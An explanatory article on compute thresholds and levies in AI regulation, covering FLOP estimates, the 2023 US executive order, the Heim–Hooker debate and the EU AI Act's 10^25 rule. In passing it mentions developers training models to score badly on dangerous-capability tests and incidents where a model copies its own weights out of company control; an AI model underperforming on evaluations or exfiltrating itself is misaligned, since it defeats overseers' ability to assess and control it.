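# Compute Thresholds and Compute Levies in AI Regulation and Public Funding

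## Training compute and the two ways of using it in policy

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Governments began writing it into rules in 2023. President Biden's executive order of October that year required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models above 10^25. Some US states have since passed laws with similar thresholds. Separate proposals would tax computing power to pay for public needs or to slow AI development. Both approaches depend on counting operations or measuring a proxy, such as hours of chip time.

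### What a FLOP is

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOPs) used to train a model. Each operation is one addition or multiplication of two numbers, in a format that lets a chip handle very large and very small values. Chip makers advertise speed, which is the number of operations per second. The two are easy to mix up because writers often use "FLOPs" for the total and "FLOPS" for the speed.

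*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives an example with Nvidia's A100, an AI chip from 2020. At its top speed of 312 trillion operations per second, the chip performs about 1.9 x 10^20 operations in a week and would need roughly 10,000 years to reach 10^26. Most of the argument has been about thresholds for total operations, but some rules concern speed. The 2023 order also covered computing clusters able to perform more than 10^20 operations per second, whatever their owners did with them.

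### Estimating the total for a language model

Developers rarely tally operations one by one. They estimate the total from two numbers they know before training starts. One is the count of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model. The other is the count of training tokens, the words and pieces of words in the text that the model learns from. The standard estimate is:

operations ≈ 6 x parameters x training tokens

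The factor of 6 comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). For every token, the computer first runs a forward pass, which predicts the next token. This pass multiplies each parameter by an incoming value and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. The computer then compares the prediction with the actual next token and runs a backward pass to work out how each parameter should change. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations because it uses each parameter in two multiply-and-add steps, one to carry the error back to the previous layer and one to calculate the parameter's correction. Together, the two passes take about six operations per parameter for each token.

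Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a convenient test case because Meta published the inputs. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the model has 405 billion parameters and its main training run covered 15.6 trillion tokens. So:

6 x (4.05 x 10^11) x (1.56 x 10^13) ≈ 3.8 x 10^25 operations

That is nearly four times the EU's line and a bit over a third of the 2023 American one.

The formula ignores most of the computation in attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the others in a passage. This computation grows with the length of the passage. For Llama the omission is small. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, compared the formula's figure with a detailed count of 4.06 x 10^25 and found a gap of about 6%. In small models attention can use more compute than everything else combined, as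 *From Bytes to Ideas* (2025) points out, but these models are far below the legal thresholds.

A larger error can come from counting the wrong parameters. Many recent models use a design called a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only part of the network. The formula should therefore include only the active parameters, those used to process a given token. *UberWeb* (2026) lists one such model, Trinity Large, with 400 billion parameters in total and 13 billion active ones, and puts its training at 1.3 x 10^24 operations over 17 trillion tokens. Using all 400 billion would give about 4 x 10^25, which would wrongly place the model well over the EU threshold instead of well under it.

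The other way to estimate the total uses the hardware. Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines for providers of general-purpose models, the estimate is the number of chips multiplied by the seconds they ran, their top speed, and the share of that speed they achieved. The last factor matters a lot because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Meta trained the 405B model on up to 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the generation after the A100, and got about 400 trillion useful operations per second from each, around 41% of the maximum. At that rate, the whole run would take roughly 67 days.

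The two methods should give the same figure, but they often differ slightly. Erben and colleagues cite differences of up to a factor of two and recommend that developers report both estimates. The Commission lets developers choose any method, provided that in their best judgement the estimate is accurate to within 30%. A developer could therefore report 8 x 10^24 in good faith when the true figure was just above 10^25.

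### Chip-hours and dollars

A total like 10^26 operations is easier to understand when converted into chip time and money. At the speed Meta achieved, an H100 performs 4 x 10^14 useful operations per second, so 10^26 operations would take 2.5 x 10^11 seconds of chip time, or about 69 million chip-hours. That would cost about $140 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. A cluster the size of Meta's would need close to six months, and 100,000 of the same chips would need about a month.

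Every input here is debatable. Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, did the same calculation in March 2024 in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* and got half the price. Clark also assumed $2 an hour and similar efficiency, but used 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. Shorter numbers are less precise, but a chip can process about twice as many of them per second.

| Total operations | Chip and number format | Useful operations per second | Price per chip-hour | Chip-hours | Cost |
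|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | H100, 16-bit | 4 x 10^14 | $2.00 | 6.9 million | $14 million |
| 10^26 | H100, 16-bit | 4 x 10^14 | $2.00 | 69 million | $139 million |
| 10^26 | H100, 8-bit (Clark) | 8 x 10^14 | $2.00 | 35 million | $69 million |
| 10^26 | A100, 16-bit (Clark) | 1.9 x 10^14 | $0.80 | about 150 million | $119 million |

These prices assume a single run in which nothing goes wrong. Clark multiplied by 1.5 to allow for bugs and hardware failures, and doing the same here would raise the $139 million to about $210 million. Salaries, data and the many smaller experiments before a big run are extra. So $140 million is a fair estimate of the computing cost of crossing 10^26 with H100s at that price, but it substantially understates the cost of developing a frontier model.

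For the legal count, the Commission tells developers to count every operation equally, whatever its precision. The Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute*, an issue brief from an industry body of large AI developers, recommends the same. Erben and colleagues explain that, at an equal number of operations, a model trained with 32-bit numbers performs only marginally better than one trained with 16-bit numbers. The rule seems sensible, but it means a developer who halves the number of bits can reach the same legal threshold for about half the money.

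### Why more compute has tended to give more ability

Training has several stages. In pre-training, the computer adjusts the model's parameters to improve its predictions of the next token in an enormous body of text. This stage gives the model its general knowledge of language, facts and code. Developers then use post-training to make the model follow instructions and to strengthen particular skills. In reinforcement learning, an important post-training method, the model produces many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. The grader can be a person, another model, or an automatic check such as running the code. Inference is the computation that takes place when people use the finished model.

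The link between compute and ability is clearest for pre-training. More parameters let a model represent more patterns, and more text gives it more examples of them, but both require more operations. Researchers track the result with the loss, an average penalty for bad predictions. Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss falls along a smooth curve as compute grows, if developers divide the compute well between model size and data. By their fit, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about 11%, which is a large part of why people in this field describe compute in powers of ten.

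A lower loss is only useful if it improves performance on real tasks, and that link is looser than the one between compute and loss. Before training its largest model, Meta trained small models with at most 10^22 operations, related their loss to scores on a set of science questions, and extrapolated to a run several thousand times larger. The forecast was slightly too low. According to Erben and colleagues, compute predicts overall performance across many tasks fairly well, but it is an unreliable guide to any single task. The relationship between compute and performance also changes over time. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, describes how better software reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of performance.

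Reinforcement learning has further complicated the relationship between pre-training compute and model ability. In May 2025 Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, told Patel in *How Does Claude 4 Think?* that the technique had "finally worked" in language models, though he said this had been conclusively proven only in competitive programming and mathematics so far. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the pace of improvement on Epoch's index of model abilities nearly doubled in April 2024. This roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Pre-training compute did not rise at the same rate. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025) cites an Epoch estimate that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less pre-training compute than its predecessor.

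Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 that the count should include only pre-training. They wrote that post-training usually added around 1% to the total, and at most about 14% in the largest normal case they knew of. A year later Heim co-authored the Joint Research Centre study, which favours counting everything that directly changes the final model's parameters. By then the Chinese company DeepSeek had spent about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on post-training, which the study acknowledges its authors would probably not have foreseen a year earlier. The simple formula also fits reinforcement learning poorly. When the model generates an attempt that the developer throws away, the computer runs only a forward pass, which takes about two operations per parameter per token. The formula's factor of 6 is too high for that work, and a hardware-based estimate handles it better.

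Training compute excludes the compute used for inference, which can far exceed it. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes, a third of what training requires per token. Inference therefore overtakes training once users have put more than three times as many tokens through the model as it was trained on, which for Llama 3.1 405B is about 47 trillion tokens.

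### A threshold and a levy

A compute threshold sorts models by training compute. Developers of models above the threshold must notify a regulator, run safety tests or meet some other duty that doesn't apply below it. Heim and Koessler defend this as an "initial filter", a low-effort first pass that picks out models for closer inspection, with the actual safety measures depending on what the inspection finds. People disagree about whether compute tracks risk well enough for this purpose. A compute levy is a tax or fee on computing power. It is meant to raise money, discourage an activity by making it more expensive, or both, rather than to sort models. How much it achieves of each depends on its design.

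Thresholds and levies place different demands on how compute is measured. For a threshold, the regulator only has to know whether a model is above or below it. If the threshold is 10^26, an error of a factor of two is harmless for a model at 10^24 or 10^27 and serious only for models close to 10^26. Heim and Koessler say that the exact counting method is not critical while the largest training runs grow about fourfold a year. That seems right for the biggest developers, who will pass any fixed threshold soon enough, but less so for a smaller company just below one, since the choice of method could put it over.

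Under a levy on operations, any error in the count changes the amount owed. Suppose a government charged ten cents per 10^18 operations. A run of 10^26 would owe $10 million. Llama 3.1 405B would owe $3.8 million by the simple formula and $4.06 million by the detailed count, although both counts put it on the same side of a threshold at 10^25 or 10^26. If the hardware method and the parameter method disagreed by a factor of two, one would produce twice the tax of the other.

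In other respects a threshold is more demanding than a levy. It works best if developers know whether a model will cross it before the model is in use, and ideally before training. Erben and colleagues think developers can be sure enough about one to three weeks before the final pre-training run. A threshold also requires each operation to be assigned to a particular model. Suppose a developer trains ten models with 10^25 operations each and combines them into one mixture of experts. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest component, or 10^25 operations. The Commission's guidelines include the compute behind all the weights that go into the new model, which points to 10^26. A levy doesn't require this choice, because the developer has already paid for each operation once, wherever the results ended up. The calculation for a levy can also wait until the end of the year.

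Policymakers designing a levy must choose which computing it covers. A charge on training alone would miss inference, which accounts for 44% of OpenAI's compute, according to one estimate cited by Transformer. A charge on all AI computing would avoid that gap and remove the need to separate training from use, which reinforcement learning has made harder. But nobody outside a company has a trustworthy way to count the operations its chips perform. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews the existing methods. Cloud companies already record chip-hours, chip types and power draw for billing, but these records don't cover machines that AI developers own and run themselves. The H100 has counters for its own operations, but engineers built them for debugging, and users can access them through the chip's software. Tamper-resistant meters would take an estimated 18 months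 to four years to develop and about four more years to become widespread.

A government that wanted a levy soon would therefore probably charge for chip-hours or electricity, and accept that both are imperfect measures of training compute. In the table above, the same 10^26 operations take 69 million chip-hours with 16-bit numbers and 35 million with 8-bit ones, so a levy per chip-hour would collect about half as much from a developer using 8-bit numbers. Electricity has a different weakness, because meter readings don't distinguish AI training from other computing, such as climate simulation.

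To apply compute thresholds, governments mostly rely on figures that developers report themselves. Ansari finds that this is true of the EU and US rules and the UK's voluntary arrangements, and that none of the three has set up an independent technical check. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators estimate compute from both hardware and parameters, and treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. They also suggest investigating any model that performs unusually well for its declared compute. The first check catches careless reporting far better than fraud, because the developer supplies both sets of numbers. Cloud companies could provide an outside record, but around three quarters of data centres are outside Europe, and an EU regulator would need foreign cooperation to see records held there. Under-reporting compute by 20% gains nothing for a developer far above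 a threshold, but under a levy on operations it would reduce what every paying developer owes.

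## The 2023 US executive order and the case for counting compute

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order contained the first compute threshold that any government adopted, and it lasted less than fifteen months. The argument over counting compute has gone on much longer, partly because later laws reused the order's number.

### What the order required

The order targeted "dual-use foundation models", broadly capable models that could also seriously harm security, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing such models or intended to (Federal Register, 2023). The department's authority came from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence.

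A company had to report its current and planned training runs, who held the model's weights (the parameter values that training produces), and how it protected the runs and the weights. It also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to get dangerous behaviour out of a model. Until the government published testing guidance, this included any tests the company had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real events and self-replication. The order didn't require companies to run these tests or to withhold a model that did badly on them. Heim and Koessler still expected strong pressure to test, since a company with no results to report would look irresponsible.

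A company can't easily tell whether it is building a "potential dual-use foundation model", so the order set compute thresholds. Developers had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Including integer operations meant that they couldn't avoid reporting by switching number formats. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as protein sequences, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

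The order required owners of large computing clusters to report where the clusters were and how much computing power they had. The rule covered machines in a single data centre, linked at more than 100 gigabits per second, with a combined theoretical top speed of at least 10^20 operations per second. Reaching that speed takes roughly 100,000 H100 chips using 16-bit numbers, which could perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days at full speed.

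The order also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. Under the interim test, a report was required only if training took more than 10^26 operations and the cluster had a top speed of at least 10^20 operations per second. A foreign customer could therefore have rented a smaller cluster for a run above 10^26 operations without triggering a report. For example, the 16,384 chips that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B have a combined top speed of about 1.6 x 10^19 operations per second, a sixth of the cluster threshold, but could perform 10^26 operations in about six months.

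All these numbers were placeholders. The order told Commerce to write its own technical conditions and to update them regularly.

### Where 10^26 came from and where it went

The order's 10^26 threshold applied to models that companies had yet to build, since no known model was close to it when the order appeared. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of 2.1 x 10^25 for OpenAI's GPT-4, about a fifth of the threshold. As of July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of no model officially reported above 10^26. Inflection-2 had been officially reported above 10^25, and estimates also put GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Inflection-2.5 above that level.

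By mid-2024 a protein model called xTrimoPGLM was already six times over the biological threshold, and many others were within a factor of ten below it. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, saw no sign that these models were clearly riskier than earlier ones. The threshold also applied only to models trained "primarily" on biological data, so a developer could keep that data below half of the total and face only the higher general threshold. Pistillo and colleagues cite an analysis suggesting that such a model could still train on every known protein sequence. Heim and Koessler weren't sure that a biological threshold made sense. Specialised biological tools need about a hundredth of the compute that general models do, so a threshold low enough to cover them would also cover many laboratories.

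The order gave no reason for choosing 10^26, and Hooker found none in any of the policies that used such thresholds. Similar numbers were already circulating in Washington. Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, had proposed to a Senate committee in April 2023 that companies report training runs above 10^27. Later that year his colleague Jeff Alstott suggested 10^26. Neither testimony proves where the drafters got their figure. The most likely explanation is that they wanted a round number safely above the compute used to train GPT-4.

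The Commerce Department never finished replacing the placeholders. It proposed a rule for cloud companies in January 2024 and one for developers that September, but neither was final when President Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025. Three days later, he issued another order requiring a review of everything done under the 2023 order.

In Biden's last week in office, the Commerce Department had also issued an export rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which required a licence to send abroad the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, unless the weights were already public. This was a much heavier duty than reporting, but it used the same unexplained threshold. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, days before companies had to comply.

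### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler argue that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and that more capable models tend to bring more risk because people can misuse them for worse things and will rely on them more. Both links are loose, so they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. They still prefer it as a first filter because the alternatives are harder to use. They rated eleven possible measures, five of which appear below. "Effective compute" is training compute adjusted upwards for better methods.

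| Measure | Correlation with risk | Ease of measurement | Difficulty of evasion | Known before training | Ease of outside checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes | High |
| Capability tests | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No | Medium |
| Effective compute | Medium to high | Medium | Medium | No | Medium |
| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | High | No | Medium |
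| Risk estimates | High | Low | Medium | Yes | Medium |

These ratings are the two authors' first-pass judgements, and other experts might fill in the table differently. Compute does well on everything except correlation with risk, which is what a regulator ultimately cares about, so the case for it rests on practicality.

The biggest advantage of counting compute is probably timing. A duty to guard a model's weights against theft is most useful if it applies during training, and developers can estimate the compute before they start, when there is no model to test. Pistillo and colleagues add that capability tests have problems even after training. Test questions can leak into the training data, small changes in wording can shift the scores, and evaluators have no agreed standard. It is also much easier to show that a model has an ability than that it lacks one.

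A compute threshold is hard to evade because, with a given training method, using less compute produces a weaker model. By contrast, a developer who wants a low score on a dangerous-capability test can train the model to do badly on that test with little loss of its other capabilities. Heim and Koessler recognise that better methods also reduce the compute needed for a given capability, but they class this as natural progress rather than evasion, even though it has the same effect under a fixed threshold.

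Outsiders can check compute use because a cloud company can confirm how much a customer used without seeing the model's design or data. But Ansari found that governments still rely on developers' own figures.

The last advantage is that compute tracks cost. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a training run costs about $70 million at 10^26 operations and about $7 million at 10^25, so a threshold at either level would exempt most start-ups and universities. This protection weakens as computing gets cheaper. They cite a finding that the computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubles about every 2.1 years. At that pace, the $70 million run would cost about $19 million four years later.

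Since compute is easy to measure but only loosely tied to risk, Heim and Koessler would attach only light duties to a compute threshold. A company whose model crosses it should have to notify the government and evaluate the model, and the results should determine which safeguards are needed. They accept some precautions from the start, such as security for the weights, if the company can drop them once it has shown the model to be safe. Regulators already use thresholds this way in other fields. American environmental officials study a site in detail only if a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and the EU places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users. The 2023 order fit this approach fairly well, because it mostly required companies to provide information.

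Pistillo and colleagues make much the same case from a legal perspective, though Heim is one of them, so this isn't independent support. Their most original suggestion is that compute could matter in court even where no law sets a threshold. In an American negligence case, a judge may ask whether the developer could have foreseen the harm and took reasonable care to prevent it. A very large training run might be evidence that the developer should have expected a powerful model, and therefore one that could attract misuse. If a company has publicly promised to strengthen safeguards as its models become more capable, compute might also help show whether it kept that promise. This is speculative, since they point to no court that has reasoned this way and acknowledge that American courts have rarely held anyone liable for faulty software.

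Their advice on updating the threshold is more practical. A US agency normally publishes a proposed rule, collects comments and then issues the final version, which can take longer than a generation of AI models. Congress could let the agency issue a new threshold first and take comments afterwards, and could require a review at fixed intervals. It would have to grant that power explicitly, because in 2024 the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. Commerce's record under the order suggests that the worry about slow updates is justified.

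### Hooker's objections

Sara Hooker published the best-known critique of compute thresholds in July 2024, while leading the research arm of Cohere, which develops language models. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* adapted her essay into advice for policymakers. A threshold of 10^26 operations would not have covered any company's models at the time, including Cohere's, so commercial interest doesn't obviously explain the objection.

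Hooker gives evidence that small models often beat much larger ones. Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B easily outperformed BLOOM, which has 176 billion. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best daily scores among models of up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39% to 77% in roughly two years.

These comparisons are weaker than they look because they mostly compare model size, while the thresholds measure training compute. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon 180B was trained on 3.5 trillion. The standard formula gives about 7 x 10^23 operations for Llama and 3.8 x 10^24 for Falcon, so Falcon has 22 times as many parameters but used only about five times as much compute. The same formula gives about 4 x 10^23 operations for BLOOM, which was trained on 366 billion tokens, and that is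 less than for Llama 3 8B. Leaked test questions may also have raised some leaderboard scores. Even so, a model that wins with a fifth of the compute is good evidence for Hooker's underlying point that data and methods matter a great deal and keep improving.

Another objection is that developers can improve a model after the main training run while adding little or nothing to the official compute count. They can let it reason at length, generate many answers and keep the best, or give it search tools and long documents. Hooker cites estimates that such techniques can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. At the top of that range, a model trained with 10^25 operations could perform like an unenhanced one trained with 2 x 10^26. Heim and Koessler cite the same estimates but argue that developers can enhance the biggest models too, so the order of models from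 weakest to strongest may not change much. They suggest that regulators could set the threshold about ten times lower as a safety margin.

Hooker also doubts that anyone can say which abilities will appear at which scale. Scaling laws predict loss rather than specific abilities, and researchers often fit them to fewer than a hundred models. Code generation has improved fairly predictably across ten orders of magnitude of compute, but other abilities have improved erratically. If nobody can predict the scale at which a dangerous ability will emerge, regulators have no basis for choosing 10^26 over a number five times higher or lower. Some known harms, such as toxic text and leaks of private data, occur in models trained with far less compute than either the US threshold or the EU's lower one.

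Finally, Hooker complained that the policies didn't specify how to count operations when several models work together or when one developer continues training another's model. The European Commission has since filled in some of these details.

### How far the filter reply goes

Heim and Koessler replied briefly in their August 2024 revision. They granted that Hooker had raised relevant challenges, but wrote that the essay lacked nuance about the purpose of thresholds and described the existing rules inaccurately. They have a point about the rules, since Hooker treats the thresholds as static although both the American order and the EU's act provided for updates. But Commerce did not use its power to update the American threshold.

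The filter reply works well against false alarms. Hooker objects that two models trained with equal compute get the same count even if only one has had safety training, but evaluators can distinguish them in the tests that follow. The reply also answers much of the complaint about present-day harms, because Heim and Koessler would leave bias, privacy and copyright to rules that don't depend on compute.

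The case for counting compute is most convincing when the resulting duty imposes little burden. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) accepts that compute can be a poor proxy for risk and calls for careful cost-benefit analysis before governments restrict how companies deploy models, but it argues that a duty to register has almost no downside. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), whose lead author is Koessler, rejects using compute to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. By that standard, the export rule was much harder to justify than the reporting duty.

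The reply fails for a dangerous model that stays below the threshold. Follow-up tests can correct a false alarm, but nobody runs them on a model the filter has let through. Heim and Koessler concede that some low-compute models could pose significant risks, and would leave them partly to other regulation. Distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher" model, is one way this could happen. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a law firm's note, describes a student that is nearly as capable as its teacher but falls under the threshold. The regulator would hear about the teacher but might never learn of the student, particularly if another company had trained it.

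How much this matters depends on the regulator's goal. A regulator that wants to spot a dangerous ability the first time it appears anywhere can sensibly look at the largest models. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that the leading language models have consistently been the ones trained with the most compute, even if smaller models sometimes beat larger ones. Hooker's examples mostly compare newer small models with older large ones, so they are compatible with this argument.

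Tracking an ability after it has spread is much harder with a fixed threshold. If better methods cut the necessary compute tenfold, an ability that first appeared at 10^26 operations can appear at 10^25. Heim and Koessler expected such changes to be gradual and would consider lowering the threshold to follow them. But a lower threshold would cover more start-ups and universities, which they admit is a reason to raise it instead. They do not resolve this dilemma, which is more severe the faster methods improve. Measurements since then suggest that the compute needed for a given ability falls several-fold each year. Even the first purpose is now in doubt at 10^26. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer operations than that to train. This is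 stronger evidence against the 10^26 figure than against counting compute, since those models may still have been among the largest of their time.

Developers also have an incentive to stay under the threshold, even if it is described as a filter. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that thresholds give developers one more reason to economise on compute, which most of them want to do anyway. The effect is probably small for a reporting duty, because few companies would accept a weaker model to avoid paperwork, but it would grow if the duty became more burdensome.

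Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically. Regulators would rank each year's models on an index of several measures, including tests for specific risks, and examine the top 5 to 10%. The EU defines the risk of poverty in a similar way, as an income below 60% of the median. A relative threshold would not become outdated, but it would cover more models as the field grew, and developers could dilute it by releasing many small ones. Companies would also no longer know before training whether a model would be covered, because it would have to be tested first. Heim and Koessler mention a simpler version, a threshold set at one-tenth of the compute used to train the largest current model. A developer could calculate that before training, but only if it knew how much compute its rivals had used, and by then most of the leading companies had become reluctant to publish those figures.

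## The EU AI Act's 10^25 threshold

The EU's AI Act reserves its heaviest duties on general-purpose models for the most advanced models of the day. Which models count as most advanced changes over time, but the Act identifies them by a fixed threshold of 10^25 operations. Because this threshold can misclassify models, a company whose model is above it can argue that the extra duties shouldn't apply, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can impose them on a model below it.

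### From an operation count to a legal category

The Commission's online text of Article 51 classifies a model as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Article 3 defines high-impact capabilities as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It defines systemic risk as a risk specific to such capabilities that significantly affects the EU market, either through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society at large.

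Article 51 calls for "appropriate technical tools and methodologies" to measure capabilities, but the Commission had not specified any when it published its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Until it does, training compute serves as a proxy for capabilities. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have high-impact capabilities and is classified as posing systemic risk unless its provider shows otherwise.

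Lawyers disagree about whether high-impact capabilities alone put a model in the systemic-risk category. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that a model must have these capabilities and also present a systemic risk as Article 3 defines it. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model is in the category as soon as it has high-impact capabilities, and the provider has to prove that the risk is absent. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question, but the Commission will enforce the Act on its own reading until the Court rules.

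### Notifying the Commission and contesting the presumption

A provider is a company, wherever it is based, that develops a model or has one developed for it and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will.

Developers usually meet the second trigger before the first. They reserve chips long before a big run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before pre-training starts. A developer planning to repeat the training of Llama 3.1 405B would know by then that the run would take 3.8 x 10^25 operations. It would have to report this estimate to two significant digits and describe how it was calculated.

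A developer whose estimate is below the threshold has to keep counting training compute even after release, because the Commission treats all later training by the same company as part of the same model. If a company puts a model on sale after training it with 9 x 10^24 operations, then uses another 1.5 x 10^24 on reinforcement learning, the total reaches 1.05 x 10^25 and the company has to notify the Commission.

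Keeping a model in-house doesn't reliably exempt it from the Act either. The Commission considers a model to be on the market if the company uses it internally for work that is essential to a product or service for others, or that affects people's rights in the EU. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that unreleased models are out of scope.

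A provider that wants to contest the presumption sends its arguments with the notification. The obvious argument is that the model isn't among the most advanced. The provider must support this with whatever it knows about the model's capabilities, including actual or forecast benchmark scores, and the Commission strongly advises adding details such as the model's size, data and training methods. The Commission also considers how far the compute exceeds 10^25, so a model at 1.2 x 10^25 has a stronger case than one at 2 x 10^26. The burden of proof is on the provider, whose arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question.

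The provider can instead concede that the model has high-impact capabilities but argue that it presents no systemic risk. This looks much harder. The Commission won't accept safeguards as a reason, because in its view a model with good safeguards still presents the risk they are meant to reduce.

The extra duties apply while the Commission considers the provider's arguments. Before rejecting them, the Commission must show the provider a draft decision and hear its response. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end on the day it informs the provider, but the provider must notify it again if the facts change substantially. Neither Article 52 nor the guidelines set a deadline for the decision.

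### Designating a model below the threshold

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel. According to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*, the panel has 60 independent experts. The Commission must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
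- the compute used for training, or signs of it such as cost, time or energy use
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- results on benchmarks and evaluations, including how autonomous the model is and what tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it
- the number of registered end users

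Several of these have little to do with compute. A model that was cheap to train could qualify on reach if it had a very large number of business customers. In its FAQ, the Commission says that autonomy and tool use could be decisive for models behind AI agents.

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) applies the criteria to ESM3, a protein model trained with about 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold. It argues that the Commission could still designate the model, partly because of the specific type of data it takes in and produces. The case is weaker on whether ESM3 is a general-purpose model, which it must be to be designated. The Commission's usual test is whether a model can generate language, images or video, so a protein model would have to count as an exception.

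A provider's duties after a designation begin when the Commission informs it. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, and again six months after each refusal. If a company hid that its model crossed 10^25, the Commission can also designate the model, but the duties apply from the moment of crossing and the company may be fined.

The Act uses designation to address the objection that a compute threshold misses dangerous small models. Designation gives the Commission the legal power to act, but the Commission still has to find the model. At present, providers have to notify the Commission only on the basis of compute, so a provider well below the threshold doesn't have to report that its model is unusually capable.

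### What crossing the threshold adds

All providers of general-purpose models have some duties, mostly concerning documentation and copyright. The Act exempts many open-source providers from some of them, unless their model presents systemic risk.

| Duty | General-purpose model | General-purpose model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation and inform companies that build on the model | Yes, with an open-source exemption | Yes |
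| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes, with an open-source exemption | Yes |
| Adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes |
| Notify the Commission of the classification | No | Yes |
| Evaluate the model, including tests that try to provoke dangerous behaviour | No | Yes |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | No | Yes |
| Record and report serious incidents | No | Yes |
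| Protect the model and its hardware against attack | No | Yes |

The risk duties apply throughout the model's life, which the Commission defines as beginning when the large pre-training run starts. Serious incidents include cyberattacks on the model, theft of its weights, and cases in which the model copies its own weights out of the company's control.

A provider can show that it complies by following a voluntary code of practice, which sets out more specific measures. The Commission then focuses on checking whether the provider follows it. A provider that doesn't sign has to explain its own methods and can expect more requests for information and for access to its models.

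### What counts as a general-purpose model, and which operations count

The July 2025 guidelines also set a lower compute threshold. The Commission will normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The preamble to the Act suggests that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general-purpose. By the standard formula, training a billion-parameter model takes 10^23 operations at about 17 trillion tokens.

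The Commission supports the figure with eight unnamed example models, which used between 7.5 x 10^22 and 6.5 x 10^23 operations. The examples also show that a smaller model can use more training compute than a larger one. A model with 600 million parameters is above the figure because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, while one with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, is below it. The Commission had proposed a different value during its consultation, and changed it after dropping several smaller research models from its examples as unrepresentative.

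Since 10^23 is only an indication, whether a model is general-purpose depends on what it can do. A model trained with 10^24 operations isn't general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech or only play chess. An unusually versatile model could be general-purpose below 10^23.

The Commission applies the 10^25 threshold to cumulative training compute. Providers must generally include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This covers pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data, meaning training material written by another model. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute used to generate all 100 counts.

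They can leave out:

- synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- evaluations and red-teaming
- experiments that only teach the researchers something
- the training of a teacher model used for distillation
- the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning
- calculations that the computer repeats to save memory

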